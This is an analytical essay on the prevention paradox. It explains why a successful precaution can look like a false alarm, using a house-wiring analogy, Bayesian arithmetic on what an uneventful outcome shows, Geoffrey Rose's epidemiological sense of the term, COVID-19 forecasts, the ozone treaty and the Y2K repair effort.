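# Averted threats mistaken for false alarms: the prevention paradox

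## How can a successful precaution come to look like a false alarm?

An electrician inspects an old house and warns the owner that the wiring behind the kitchen wall could overheat and start a fire. The owner pays to have it replaced. Ten years later, neither she nor a neighbour who kept his old wiring has had a fire, and she starts to wonder whether the electrician sold her a job she did not need.

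A homeowner who replaces her old wiring on an electrician's advice, and then goes ten years without a fire, may suspect that he exaggerated the danger. Perhaps he did. But if the old wiring was about to fail, those ten years are exactly what she paid for. This is popularly called the prevention paradox, though it involves no logical contradiction. A precaution that succeeds removes the visible evidence that anyone needed it, so the owner's own experience is a poor guide to how far she should trust the next electrician.

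### The histories behind a quiet outcome

Suppose an outsider knows only that somebody gave a warning, that somebody acted on it, and that no visible harm followed. The episode is then an apparent false alarm. Whether it was a real one is a further matter, because at least four histories would leave the same record. For the house they run like this:

1. An averted threat. The old wiring would have caught fire, and replacing it prevented the fire.
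2. A threat called off for other reasons. The old wiring could not carry the load of the owner's electric heaters, but she switched to gas that same month and threw the heaters out. The house would have been safe with the old wires still in the wall.
3. A false alarm in the strict sense, a warning of a danger that did not exist. The electrician misread a sound installation, or made the fault up.
4. A real threat, missed by luck. The electrician replaced the wrong circuit. The dangerous one is still in the wall and has so far not sparked near anything that burns.

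All four cases look the same to the owner, who gets a warning and a repair bill and never has a fire. Whether the repair made any difference depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had she not acted, which nobody can observe. If the repair averted a threat, the counterfactual is a fire. In the other three cases, it is the same uneventful decade she had with the repair.

The three histories in which the repair achieved nothing call for different responses. If the threat went away with the heaters, the electrician was competent and she should listen to him again. If he mistook safe wiring for dangerous wiring, she should find another electrician. If he replaced the wrong circuit, she is still in danger. A person who reasons "nothing happened, so there was nothing to fear" has picked one of the four histories without evidence that favours it.

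Large precautions are even harder to judge, because they are usually necessary in some cases and unnecessary in others. A programme that repairs ten thousand machines might prevent serious failures in a few hundred and waste its money on the rest, so the question of whether the threat was real has no single answer.

Someone who could see inside the wall could judge better, and the electrician might have kept a piece of scorched insulation. But most people who judge a precaution never see such evidence, and in an epidemic, successful control keeps it out of their sight. *Mechanics of pandemics*, a paper on how outbreaks spread, explains that when a disease sends many of the infected to intensive care and hospitals have few beds, governments can protect the hospitals only by holding infections at a very low level. Hardly anyone then has a sick friend or relative. The paper therefore predicts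 a wide gap between the danger and people's experience of it where control succeeds. People usually check a warning by looking around them, which is misleading in this case. But they would also see few sick people in an outbreak that was never going to spread, so the absence of sick friends neither supports nor discredits the precaution.

### Rose's paradox and the popular one

The phrase "prevention paradox" originally had another meaning. It comes from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's *Strategy of prevention* (1981), a paper on heart disease in the *British Medical Journal*. Doctors tend to concentrate on the patients at greatest risk, such as those with very high cholesterol or blood pressure. Rose pointed out that such patients are few. People with middling readings each run a smaller risk, but there are so many of them that they can account for most of the cases.

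He later illustrated the arithmetic with figures on Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had 0.7 affected births per thousand, compared with 13.1 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But the younger women had 78% of all babies, so they had about half of the affected babies, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13% of the affected babies.

A health service that wants to prevent most heart attacks must therefore change the habits of a great many people who would mostly have been fine anyway. This is why Rose wrote, in a line quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*, that a measure that "brings much benefit to the population offers little to each participating individual". Later writers disagree about which half of the argument to call the paradox. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, for instance, uses the name for the observation that most of the burden of a disease can come from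 people at low or moderate risk. The two halves belong together, since the cases are spread across so many low-risk people that each of them gains little.

Rose's paradox does not require anyone to be mistaken. A man who cuts down on fat and stays well may say that he would probably have stayed well anyway, and on Rose's account he is right. In the popular sense of "prevention paradox", a person who says the same thing after a successful precaution is wrong. This popular version arises only when people draw the wrong conclusion from an uneventful outcome, or at least have no means of drawing the right one.

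Still, it is easy to see why people slide from one sense to the other. Rose himself remarked that preventive medicine earns few grateful patients because its successes are non-events. Other public health writers made the same point well before COVID-19. *The paradox of prevention* holds that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens", a line that The Conversation's *The rule of rescue* traces to a 1996 article in the *British Medical Journal*. Both pieces imagine a television hospital drama about prevention, whose viewers would tune in next week to learn whether somebody's blood pressure was still down.

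Peter Franzkowiak's *Präventionsparadox*, the entry on the term in a German federal glossary of public health, explains Rose's sense and then notes that writers on vaccination use the word differently. They use it to describe what can happen after a population accepts a vaccine. Cases fall, and people gradually forget what the disease looks like. Because they still see the vaccine's side effects, these begin to seem worse than the disease. Trust drops, fewer people get vaccinated, and outbreaks can return, after which willingness to vaccinate may rise again.

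COVID-19 made the popular sense of "prevention paradox" widely known. Governments closed schools and shops to prevent deaths, and wherever the closures worked, people could point to the low number of deaths and ask why the closures had been needed. Maclean's, in *Weaponizing the paradox of prevention*, called this a catch-22, because the better a country flattened the curve of infections, the more its people would doubt that they had needed to try so hard. Some writers credited the idea to Rose. *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking* described the public's tendency to undervalue or resent the hidden benefits of prevention as a modern example of his paradox, but this goes well beyond what he said in 1981.

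In April 2020, the philosopher of science Maarten Boudry gave a careful early account of this mistake in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*. His main example was a report published on 16 March by epidemiologists at Imperial College London, who had modelled the effects of the virus in Britain under different policies. They projected that if it spread unchecked, about half a million people would die and patients would need thirty times the available intensive-care beds. Under the milder measures that the government then favoured, they projected around 250,000 deaths. Within days the government moved to much stricter measures. Neil Ferguson, the report's lead author, then lowered his forecast of the death toll, and sceptics took this as an admission of error. Ferguson replied that he had lowered it because of the new measures, and that his estimate for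 a Britain without them had not changed.

Boudry argued that a critic of the lockdown should compare its costs with the deaths that would have occurred without it, rather than with the actual death toll. He also granted that the model might have been wrong. This concession deserves more space than he gives it, because his comparison requires an estimate of deaths without a lockdown, and the only one available came from the disputed model.

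In a May 2021 opinion piece for the German newspaper *Die Welt*, summarised in CASSIS's *Das Präventionsparadox-Paradox* (2021), the philosopher Markus Gabriel complained that "horror forecasts" had served to justify severe restrictions of basic rights, and that it was pseudo-scientific nonsense to attribute their failure to the prevention paradox. His dismissal goes too far, since some forecasts do fail because people act on them, but it is a fair warning about how people use the phrase. The prevention paradox explains how a real threat could look unreal after it was averted, but it gives no reason to think that a particular threat was real. Anyone who invokes it to defend a forecast still has to show that the precaution worked, because otherwise any failed forecast could be excused in the same way.

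Boudry comes close to this mistake himself. He criticizes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer for listing past epidemics, such as the 2009 swine flu, that killed fewer people than the authorities had feared, without considering what the authorities did to prevent deaths. The criticism is reasonable, but a virus that was milder than expected would also have killed fewer people, and Boudry gives no evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

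### Three neighbouring terms

"Preparedness paradox" is now nearly synonymous with "prevention paradox". People use it when preparation has kept the damage small and the public therefore concludes that the danger was small. It also covers cases where harm still occurs but is reduced, as when a storm strikes a town that has already evacuated. The phrase has an older, unrelated use that concerns budgets rather than averted threats. In July 1949, at hearings about a toll crossing of San Francisco Bay, General Omar Bradley told a congressional subcommittee that military planners faced a preparedness paradox because readiness could cost enough to bankrupt the country, yet the army could not do its job without it.

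A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that prompts the action that makes it untrue. In the Bible, Jonah announced the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants mended their ways, and God spared the city. The term describes how a forecast affects an event, whatever people believe afterwards, and the people of Nineveh had no reason to conclude that Jonah had been bluffing. The prevention paradox can also occur without a prediction. A routine service can prevent a brake failure that nobody had predicted, and the driver may still resent paying for the service.

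The economist Alex Tabarrok added the term "prophet's paradox" in an April 2025 paper on pandemic preparation, which he excerpted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *The Prophet's Paradox*. He writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". Everyone blames the captain of the *Titanic* for hitting the iceberg, he observes, but he asks how much credit the captain would have received for steering round it. A critic of the paper unintentionally illustrated the paradox by citing the ozone warnings of the 1980s as predictions of a disaster that never came, although an international treaty had cut the chemicals responsible. Tabarrok's formula treats the loss of credit as a matter of degree. It also assumes that the prophet was right and that belief led to action that worked, but a prophet whom everyone believes about an imaginary danger also deservedly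 loses credit.

### Misjudging a precaution and ignoring the next warning

Tabarrok makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that when a precaution succeeds, people see that no disaster came and infer that the precaution was an overreaction. The second is that this misjudgement weakens their response to the next warning, because it erodes trust and makes the necessary measures harder to take. The fear in Maclean's was that the damage could spread to other dangers, with successful sacrifices against the virus making action on climate change harder.

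Either claim could hold without the other. The homeowner may decide that the electrician cheated her and still call him as soon as she smells burning, because a fire is too serious to risk. Or she may understand that the new wiring saved her home but turn down the next job because she has no money left, in which case her response has weakened without any misjudgement. The cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier warnings seemed false, is a broader pattern. It could arise after any of the four histories, including a false alarm that people judged correctly.

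The early British campaign against diphtheria shows how hard it is to tell whether a precaution's success has made people think it unnecessary. According to *Vaccinating Britain* (2019), free immunisation of children began on a national scale in 1940, when the country had more than 46,000 cases and 2,480 deaths. By 1950 there were 962 cases and 49 deaths. Medical officials worried that parents who no longer saw the disease would stop bringing their children. The number of children immunised did fall suddenly in 1950, but the drop alone does not show that parents had come to think the vaccine unnecessary. They could have stayed away for other reasons, such as worry about the injection itself.

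Tabarrok's argument about governments has a similar gap. He reasons that politicians gain more from handling emergencies than from avoiding them because voters give little credit for disasters that never happen. He cites the official British inquiry into COVID-19, which found that planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease and neglected to plan for stopping its spread. That finding doesn't establish why they did so. In his abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), Tabarrok also blames bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame, either of which could have produced the same plans. Boudry writes that South Korea took the coronavirus seriously from the start, probably because of its bad experience with SARS and MERS. But those outbreaks had done visible harm, so they provide little evidence of how people behave after a warning that wasn't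 followed by visible harm.

Two historical episodes are documented well enough to examine the claims more closely. In the years before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to repair date faults in their computer systems. Few serious failures followed, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated. In the spring of 1973, Israel put its army on heightened readiness against an Egyptian attack that did not come, and historians still dispute whether Egypt had intended to attack that spring.

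## What does it prove when nothing happens?

A quiet outcome is usually very weak evidence that a danger was exaggerated, although skeptics of either danger can point to the quiet that followed. A short calculation using Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives a sense of how weak it is.

### How far quiet should move a belief

The calculation needs three numbers:

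- p is the prior chance that the threat is real, meaning the chance that a well-informed person would have given it before anyone knew the outcome.
- d is the chance that a real threat strikes if everyone ignores it.
- e is the chance that the precaution stops a real threat that would otherwise have struck.

A real threat does harm only if it was going to strike and the precaution fails to stop it. The chance of both is d(1 − e), so a real threat stays quiet with probability

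q = 1 − d(1 − e)

A threat that was never real is certain to stay quiet. Once nothing has happened, then, the chance that the threat was real is

pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Here pq is the chance that the threat was real and nothing happened, and 1 − p is the chance that there was no threat.

Suppose 10,000 homeowners get the electrician's warning and all of them pay for new wiring. Let p be 0.5, so 5,000 of them had dangerous wiring. Let d be 0.9, so 4,500 of those would have had a fire within ten years without the new wiring. Let e be 0.95, so the new wiring prevents 4,275 of these fires and the other 225 still happen. That leaves 9,775 owners who go ten years without a fire, of whom 4,775, or about 49%, had dangerous wiring. An owner who began with a 50% estimate that her wiring was dangerous should therefore hardly change it.

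If she forgot about the repair and reasoned as if e were 0, she would expect nine in ten of the 5,000 dangerous houses to burn. That would leave 500 dangerous houses that didn't burn, along with the 5,000 that were always safe. She would then put the chance that her own wiring was dangerous at 500 in 5,500, or about 9%. Ignoring the repair is her only mistake, but it raises her estimate of the chance that the electrician was wrong from 50% to about 91%.

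The chance that the danger was real, 49%, is higher than the chance that the repair prevented a fire. Of the owners who had a quiet decade, about 44% avoided a fire because of the new wiring. Another 5% had dangerous wiring that would not have caused a fire in those ten years even without the repair. The formula includes in this group both threats called off for other reasons and threats that did no harm by luck. The remaining 51% never had dangerous wiring.

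A hostile government is less predictable than faulty wiring, because it may prepare an attack and then decide against it. Suppose that p and e stay the same but d is only 0.4, because the opponent might well not have attacked even without the precaution. If spring passes without an attack, the chance that the threat was real is still about 49%. But the chance that the precaution averted an attack is now only about 19%, with 30% for a real threat that would not have led to an attack anyway and 51% for no threat at all. So someone could establish that an enemy had seriously prepared for war and still have a poor case that the defenders' alert prevented it.

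The better the precaution, the less anyone can learn when nothing happens. If e were 1, q would be 1 too, and the belief would not change. Boudry makes this point in the title of his article, which is about learning less from a virus that people contain. This also helps explain why arguments over averted threats last so long. If one owner was 90% sure of the danger beforehand and her husband gave it 10%, the quiet decade should bring them to 89.6% and 9.6%, so they can keep disagreeing for the rest of their lives without either being irrational.

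### The tiger repellent

Ten years without a fire can't prove the electrician right. Since q is never more than 1, a quiet period can lower the probability that the threat was real or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it. A fire despite the repair would have shown the owner that the danger was real, so the absence of a fire must be at least slight evidence that it wasn't. The evidence is only slight in the example because only 225 in 10,000 owners would have had a fire after the repair.

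A quiet decade also doesn't show that the repair worked. If the electrician had billed the 10,000 owners without doing any work, 5,500 of them would still have had a quiet decade, and some would have recommended him to their friends. In Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster*, an essay on this problem, a former technical-support worker recalls a colleague who had never had an accident and called himself a "careful driver", although he drove home drunk from the bar.

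An observer who drops to 9% has therefore not always overlooked something. If the precaution was useless, 9% is the right answer. An owner who thinks the electrician was equally likely to have done the job properly or done nothing should end up at about 35%. So a sceptic may have good reasons to doubt that a precaution worked.

Some sceptics say that claims about averted threats are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible outcome could count against them. A disaster would be taken as proof that the warning was right, and the absence of one as proof that the precautions worked. Quiet Babylon writes that "the symptoms of an overblown response and a successful response are exceedingly similar", and compares the problem to tiger repellent sold in New York City, where the seller can point to the absence of tigers as evidence that it works.

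This is a fair objection to anyone who treats quiet as proof, but people can sometimes test whether a precaution averted a threat. We laugh at the tiger repellent because we already know that no tigers roam New York. We know this without relying on the repellent, because we know roughly where tigers live and that people who walk about the city without it also get home safely. In a village at the edge of a tiger reserve, the seller's claim would be worth checking. The villagers could look for paw prints, or ask how people were faring in the next village, where nobody had bought repellent. A sceptic who said that there had never been a tiger would need this kind of evidence as much as the seller does.

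### Evidence that can separate the histories

At least four kinds of evidence can help, and each has its own way of misleading people.

If the electrician kept a piece of scorched insulation found before the repair, the owner has a reason to raise p that does not depend on what happened afterwards. But a fault may never cause a fire. A cracked casing might have lasted another fifty years, and a man who sells repairs has an interest in counting every crack. Running the full load of the house through the old wire on a workbench to see whether it burns would be much better, because we would then learn something about d as well.

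*Comparison with those who did little.* The owner can learn far more from the neighbour who kept his old wiring than from her own house. Suppose the same builder wired both houses, so the original wiring was dangerous in both or in neither, and the neighbour uses as much electricity as she does. If both houses go a decade without incident, the chance that the wiring was dangerous falls from 50% to about 9%. The forgetful owner reached the same figure by mistake, but here it is justified because the neighbour's house really did go without the repair.

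Such comparisons are rarely that simple. People who skip a precaution may have faced less risk to begin with, as the neighbour would have if he owned no electric heaters. They may also benefit from other people's precautions. An unvaccinated child in a well-vaccinated town may escape diphtheria because nobody nearby can pass it on, so her good health is not evidence that the vaccine was unnecessary. Both problems matter when sceptics compare countries that spent heavily on year 2000 repairs with countries that spent little.

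Few precautions are perfect, and the harm they fail to prevent can show that the threat was real. If a fire starts in old cable that the electrician missed when rewiring a house, his warning was not a false alarm. It is harder to work out how much more harm there would have been without the precaution. In the example, 225 owners had a fire despite an excellent repair that prevented 4,275 others. But a useless repair would have left the same 225 fires if only 250 of the 10,000 houses had been dangerous to begin with. You can't tell these two cases apart by counting fires unless you also know how common the fault was.

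*Records of an opponent's intentions.* Where the danger comes from other people, d depends largely on what they meant to do, and they may have left orders, timetables or minutes of meetings. Historians of the 1973 alert rely on Egyptian sources for this reason. Such records need careful reading because armies plan many attacks that they never launch, leaders may order preparations as a bluff, and veterans tend to flatter themselves in their memoirs. Even an honest and complete record might show only that the leader had not yet decided what to do.

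### The ozone layer

The treaty to protect the ozone layer is a good case for testing this evidence because scientists have measured so much of it. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise harm living things. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and largely stopped production of CFCs and related chemicals.

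The evidence of a fault is strong, as laboratory measurements, atmospheric observations and models all support the link between these chemicals and ozone loss. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, explains that air currents carry the gases up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine and bromine. Over Antarctica, the chlorine and bromine react with the particles of very cold clouds and destroy ozone, creating the ozone hole, a region of severely thinned ozone that forms every year.

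The ozone hole is also harm that was not prevented. In the peak season of 2026 it covered an average of 9.6 million square miles, more than twice the area of the United States. So the critic in Marginal Revolution who dismissed the ozone warnings was wrong even about what happened, since part of the predicted damage occurred and remains.

The ozone hole is still there because the chemicals linger. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by only about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The same page cites the 2022 international scientific assessment, which projects that if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 values by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The International Ozone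 Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment also found industry was emitting more of some controlled gases than scientists had expected, including certain CFCs that factories still use as raw material. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

A single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026), the United Nations weather agency, ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Someone judging by single years could have called the treaty a success in 2025 and a failure in 2026, although the chemicals had hardly changed. The difference came from the weather. In 2026 the polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold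 air over Antarctica, was unusually large, which widened the area where the reactions could take place. Steinbrecht (2026), in a scientific review, notes that the slow decline of the chemicals since 2000 has had relatively little effect on such year-to-year swings.

Sunburn would be no better as a guide, because it could lead Europeans to think the treaty had failed. The Portuguese-language news report *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026) says Europe's annual dose of ultraviolet radiation has risen by up to 20% since 1995, but attributes 80% of the rise to thinner cloud cover.

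No country can show what would have happened to the ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol. Every country ratified the treaty, and even if one had not, winds would have carried its CFCs over all the others. Scientists have therefore had to use computers to simulate a world without the treaty.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated the chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. Their model let atmospheric chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another. In the simulation, average global ozone was 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. Polar ozone loss lasted all year instead of one season. By 2060, skin-reddening radiation from summer sunlight in the northern mid-latitudes had more than doubled.

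According to the Portuguese report, actual ozone between 35 and 60 degrees north is 2% below its 1964–1980 average. We can't simply subtract this from the simulated 17%, because the regions and baselines differ. But the gap is wide, and if the model is roughly right, most of it is damage that the treaty prevented.

Scientists can test a model of this kind by running it with the emissions that really occurred and checking whether it reproduces measured ozone. A good match is a reason to trust the chemistry and physics under conditions like today's, but the later part of the simulation goes well beyond them. In the simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053 and then collapses almost to zero by 2058, because stronger rising air cools the region enough for the kind of reactions that now occur over Antarctica. When those reactions would start in the tropics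 depends on how an atmosphere with far more chlorine would behave, and nobody has observed such an atmosphere.

The simulated collapse also shows that it matters when people check whether a disaster has happened. A critic who observed in 2026 that tropical ozone had not collapsed would have learned nothing about the treaty, because the ozone had not collapsed by then in the simulated world without regulation either. For that harm, d was close to zero up to 2026, whatever it would have been by 2060.

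NOAA also reports a much more modest counterfactual from Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study. He estimates that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or roughly 10% to 20%, if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. This scenario is much less speculative because it combines the weather of 2026 with an amount of chlorine and bromine that the atmosphere actually held. But it leaves out any growth in these chemicals that the treaty prevented after 2000, so it probably understates the treaty's effect.

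The "world avoided" scenario may give the treaty too much credit. With growth of 3% a year, production in 2065 would be ten times its level in 1987, when governments adopted the treaty. This assumes people would have watched the ozone disappear for nearly eighty years without acting. They seem more likely to have acted late, in which case the treaty deserves credit for the difference between acting early and acting late. The result for 2020 is more reliable, because production would have grown to only a little over two and a half times its 1987 level by then, and people would have had less time to change course.

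Whether 3% was the right growth rate to assume depends on what CFC manufacturers would have done without a treaty, which atmospheric science can't settle. The companies' records from before 1987 would be useful evidence. If they were planning new CFC factories, the assumption of steady growth looks reasonable. If they were already preparing to sell something else, production might have slowed without a treaty, in which case the simulation overstates what the treaty achieved.

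## Was the Y2K danger averted or exaggerated?

The Y2K ("year 2000") danger was partly averted and partly exaggerated. Programmers repaired a real fault, and without their work many large organisations would have had serious trouble. But the forecasts of collapse were mostly wrong, even about places that had repaired little, and some of the money went on minor systems that could have been fixed after they failed. Y2K is in one way a better test than the ozone treaty, because countries and firms differed widely in how much they did about the fault, so we can compare what happened to them.

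### The two-digit year

Early programmers had very little computer memory, so they saved some by storing 1960 as 60. To find the age of a woman born in 1960, a program running in 1998 subtracted 60 from 98 and correctly got 38. In 2000 it would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60, as FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* explained in 1999. A program might then stop at the negative age, or drop the minus sign and record a woman of 40 as 60.

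Programs that tracked debts had the same problem. A customer whose bill was due on 20 December 1999 and who paid it on 10 January 2000 was three weeks late, but a program that read 00 as 1900 would calculate that the payment was almost a century early. Errors like these could do more harm than a crash. The blogger ephektikoi (2026), a former programmer for British Columbia's health ministry, points out in *Y2K* that people notice a crash within minutes, whereas wrong results can keep causing denied claims and bad payments for weeks.

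The thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits, but programmers then also had to convert the stored records and change every other program that read them. A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for which century each year belonged to. In an example from The Conversation, the program reads 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050, and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. That program will misread 2051 as 1951. It would also misread the birth date of anyone born before 1951, so programmers had to choose a cut-off that suited the data.

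*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, notes that windowing could also fail when organisations exchanged records. If a company set its cut-off at 30 and its bank set it at 50, the company would read "40" in a shared file as 1940 and the bank would read it as 2040. Some organisations did even less and set their computers' clocks back, which the committee says was the usual repair outside the United States.

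Dates were easy to change but slow to find, because a date might be inside an account number, in code that only its long-departed author understood. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department study (Brown and Campbell, 1999), cites estimates that testing took up to half of the total cost. Even after repair and extensive checks, some experts found that 5% to 10% of software was still defective in some way.

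### What the repairs cost

People often say the repairs cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. *The Y2K problem*, a short history of the episode, gives this range without saying who calculated it. The estimates with known authors vary almost as much. The Senate committee lists several, including $320 billion from the research firm International Data Corporation and $500 billion from a *Newsweek* journalist. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing and World Bank money, put private spending at $200 billion. For the United States alone, the consultancy Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion, while Brown and Campbell put the figure at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident.

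Organisations had no agreed method for estimating the cost of repairs. Many multiplied their lines of code by a price, often a dollar a line, but the price changed. According to the Cooperation Center, repairs cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996, and people expected more than $4 by 1998 because skilled programmers would be scarce. Automated tools then brought the price down to a few pennies. Brown and Campbell report that the railway company Union Pacific had 12 million lines to deal with. Repairing them would cost $12 million at a dollar a line and $360,000 at three cents.

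It is also unclear what to count. A company that replaced its old computers in 1998 instead of 2001 might attribute the whole cost to Y2K, even though it would have bought new ones soon anyway. Meanwhile, few people counted the hours that customers and clerks lost to repairs that went wrong. The totals are good enough to show that the precaution was enormous, but too rough to show whether it was worth the money.

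### Evidence that the fault could do harm

Programmers found faults that mattered. In the 1980s, ephektikoi maintained a ministry program whose dates would have failed at the change of century. It was part of a system of several million lines of code that handled the province's health claims. Twenty-five years after the event, the Australian economist John Quiggin published a sceptical retrospective, *Y2K*. A software engineer replied in the comments that his team had found faults affecting the laboratories that tested samples for millions of patients in Queensland. He explained that samples spoil, and that a laboratory that stops for a few days must clear a backlog on top of each new day's work.

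These witnesses have an interest in believing their work was necessary, but they describe particular faults, and anyone can check that 00 minus 60 is −60. It is harder to say how much harm the faults would have done. Another commenter who worked on Y2K repairs suspected that parts of Australia's welfare system would have crashed and left large numbers of people unpaid, but he thought the repair would probably have taken only hours or days.

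Many companies had Y2K failures before 2000, because some programs were already processing dates in 2000 or later. The US government's Y2K council cited surveys in which more than 70% of companies had already experienced glitches, almost none of which the public had heard about.

More failures followed in January. The Senate committee listed many from news reports and other sources, though it could not verify every case or confirm that a date fault had caused it. One contractor for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, received about 11,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Seven of the eight computers that the Navajo Nation's police used to dispatch officers broke down, and the police worked by hand until 19 January. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down because they read the date as 1 January 1900. A court in Bari, Italy, accidentally erased its data for 1999.

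The worst case ephektikoi describes happened at a British hospital, where software for Down's syndrome screening miscalculated mothers' ages. The risk rises steeply with the mother's age, as Rose's figures showed, so these errors led the hospital to send wrong results to well over a hundred women. The software kept running without alerting anyone.

The best-known failure was the Pentagon's. At midnight Greenwich time it lost its ability to process satellite intelligence for almost three hours, and for several days afterwards it received very little data from five of the satellites. A faulty Y2K repair caused the breakdown, so the failure was a harm done by the precautions and doesn't show whether the unrepaired system would have failed. The same is true of the utility bills that reached 20,000 customers in Manatee County, Florida, a month late because of changes meant as Y2K fixes.

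Nearly all the failures on the committee's list were minor. Organisations generally repaired their most important systems first, so the systems that failed in January were mostly ones their owners had decided they could do without for a while. Sceptics take the list as evidence that the fault itself was minor, but a broken slot machine doesn't show what would have happened at a bank that hadn't repaired its systems.

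### The sceptics' case

Quiggin (2004) made the fullest case against the programme in the working paper *The Y2K scare*. He had argued in the Australian press before 2000 that the bug might never cause problems, so he was not relying much on hindsight.

Quiggin pointed out that computers fail all the time and people are used to it. Offices carry on when "the computer is down", and where a failure would be dangerous, engineers add backups or make the machine fail safely. A level-crossing gate, for example, drops shut when it loses power. Many people feared the chips embedded in lifts, pumps and power stations, because nobody could repair them without replacing the equipment. Quiggin thought it very unlikely that such machines needed the correct date to work, because if they did, changing the battery would reset the date and stop them at once.

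Brown and Campbell also thought that single date errors were usually minor, but they worried that many at once could quickly cause great confusion. Quiggin replied that the errors would be spread out. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, began their 2000 financial year in the middle of 1999, and Gartner expected 35% of all failures to come in 1999. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year. Quiggin reasoned that if 2000 had about twice as many failures as 1999, the best estimate for critical failures was still zero.

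The argument has some force, but a year without reported failures is weaker evidence than it implies. If critical failures were independent and the average number expected in 1999 was one, there would still have been a 37% chance of none. Also, the programs that had to process dates in 2000 ahead of time were often used for forecasting and scheduling, which a business can manage without for a week, while a pump that reads the current time would not reach 2000 until midnight on 31 December. The lack of reported failures in 1999 was therefore good evidence about accounting software but much weaker evidence about machinery.

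Quiggin's best evidence comes from countries that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem because it had more urgent ones. Other sceptics point to Russia and South Korea. None of these countries suffered a serious breakdown.

In February 1999, the Senate committee's earlier report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, found that half of small and medium-sized firms and more than 90% of doctors' offices had yet to act. When few of them reported trouble, the government's Y2K council explained that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. Quiggin took this as a concession, arguing that a firm that can fix a fault so quickly that nobody notices could have saved its money and waited for faults to appear, a policy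 known as "fix on failure".

Quiggin attributes the overspending to incentives. A manager who waited would get little thanks for saving money and could face blame or a lawsuit if anything broke. A manager who had everything checked could credit the repairs when nothing broke. The risk of lawsuits was greatest in the United States and substantial in other English-speaking countries, which Quiggin thinks is one reason these countries took the problem so seriously. I find this a convincing account of why managers would overspend on a small risk, but they would have had the same incentives if the risk had been large.

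### Why did the unprepared get off lightly?

This comparison resembles the one with the neighbour who kept his old wiring. It would settle the matter if those said to have done nothing had in fact done nothing, and had relied on the same computer systems as those who prepared. Defenders of the programme deny that either condition was met.

Defenders of the Y2K programme say that the countries that spent little had fewer computers to go wrong. This is plausible for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. The Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries after adjusting for the number of automated systems in each. Its index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center used these figures to defend the programme, arguing that the real range was much narrower than it appeared. But the highest figure is still 159 times the lowest,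 even though the adjustment should have removed the effect of having fewer systems.

A better version of this reply, from ephektikoi, is that the United States, Britain and Canada had decades of old mainframe code, while countries that computerised later bought newer systems that already stored four-digit years. Quiggin assumes the opposite, that less advanced countries would depend more on old equipment. Either could be true of a given country, and finding out would require an inventory of its software, which hardly anyone had. The Senate committee admitted after the event that little was known about how far other countries had automated their power and telephone networks.

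Defenders also say that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. When a software company repaired a program it sold worldwide, customers in Seoul got the same patch as customers in Chicago. Multinational companies pressed their local suppliers to prepare. In Nextgov (1999), a defender of the American effort noted that US airlines made up half of the world's aviation, so their repairs protected other countries too. People who skipped the repairs may therefore have been protected by those who made them, as an unvaccinated child is protected when most of the town is vaccinated.

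But patches could only help with software that many customers shared, not with a program that an Italian bank had written for itself in 1975. Quiggin reasonably asks why Australia did not wait, as Italy did, for the Americans to do the work. Perhaps it should have waited more than it did. Still, somebody had to go first, and a country could only wait safely if it knew that others would finish in time and that their repairs would work on its own machines.

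I think the defenders' strongest reply is that many countries started late and then worked fast. About 120 countries sent delegates to the United Nations' first Y2K meeting in December 1998, and the American coordinator, John Koskinen, thought half of them weren't sure why they were there. By the second meeting, in June 1999, nearly all of more than 170 countries had begun a serious national effort. By then they had better tools and could read the results of other people's tests instead of repeating them. This would explain how a country could spend very little and still fix its important systems. Italy, for example, had concentrated its repairs on critical systems.

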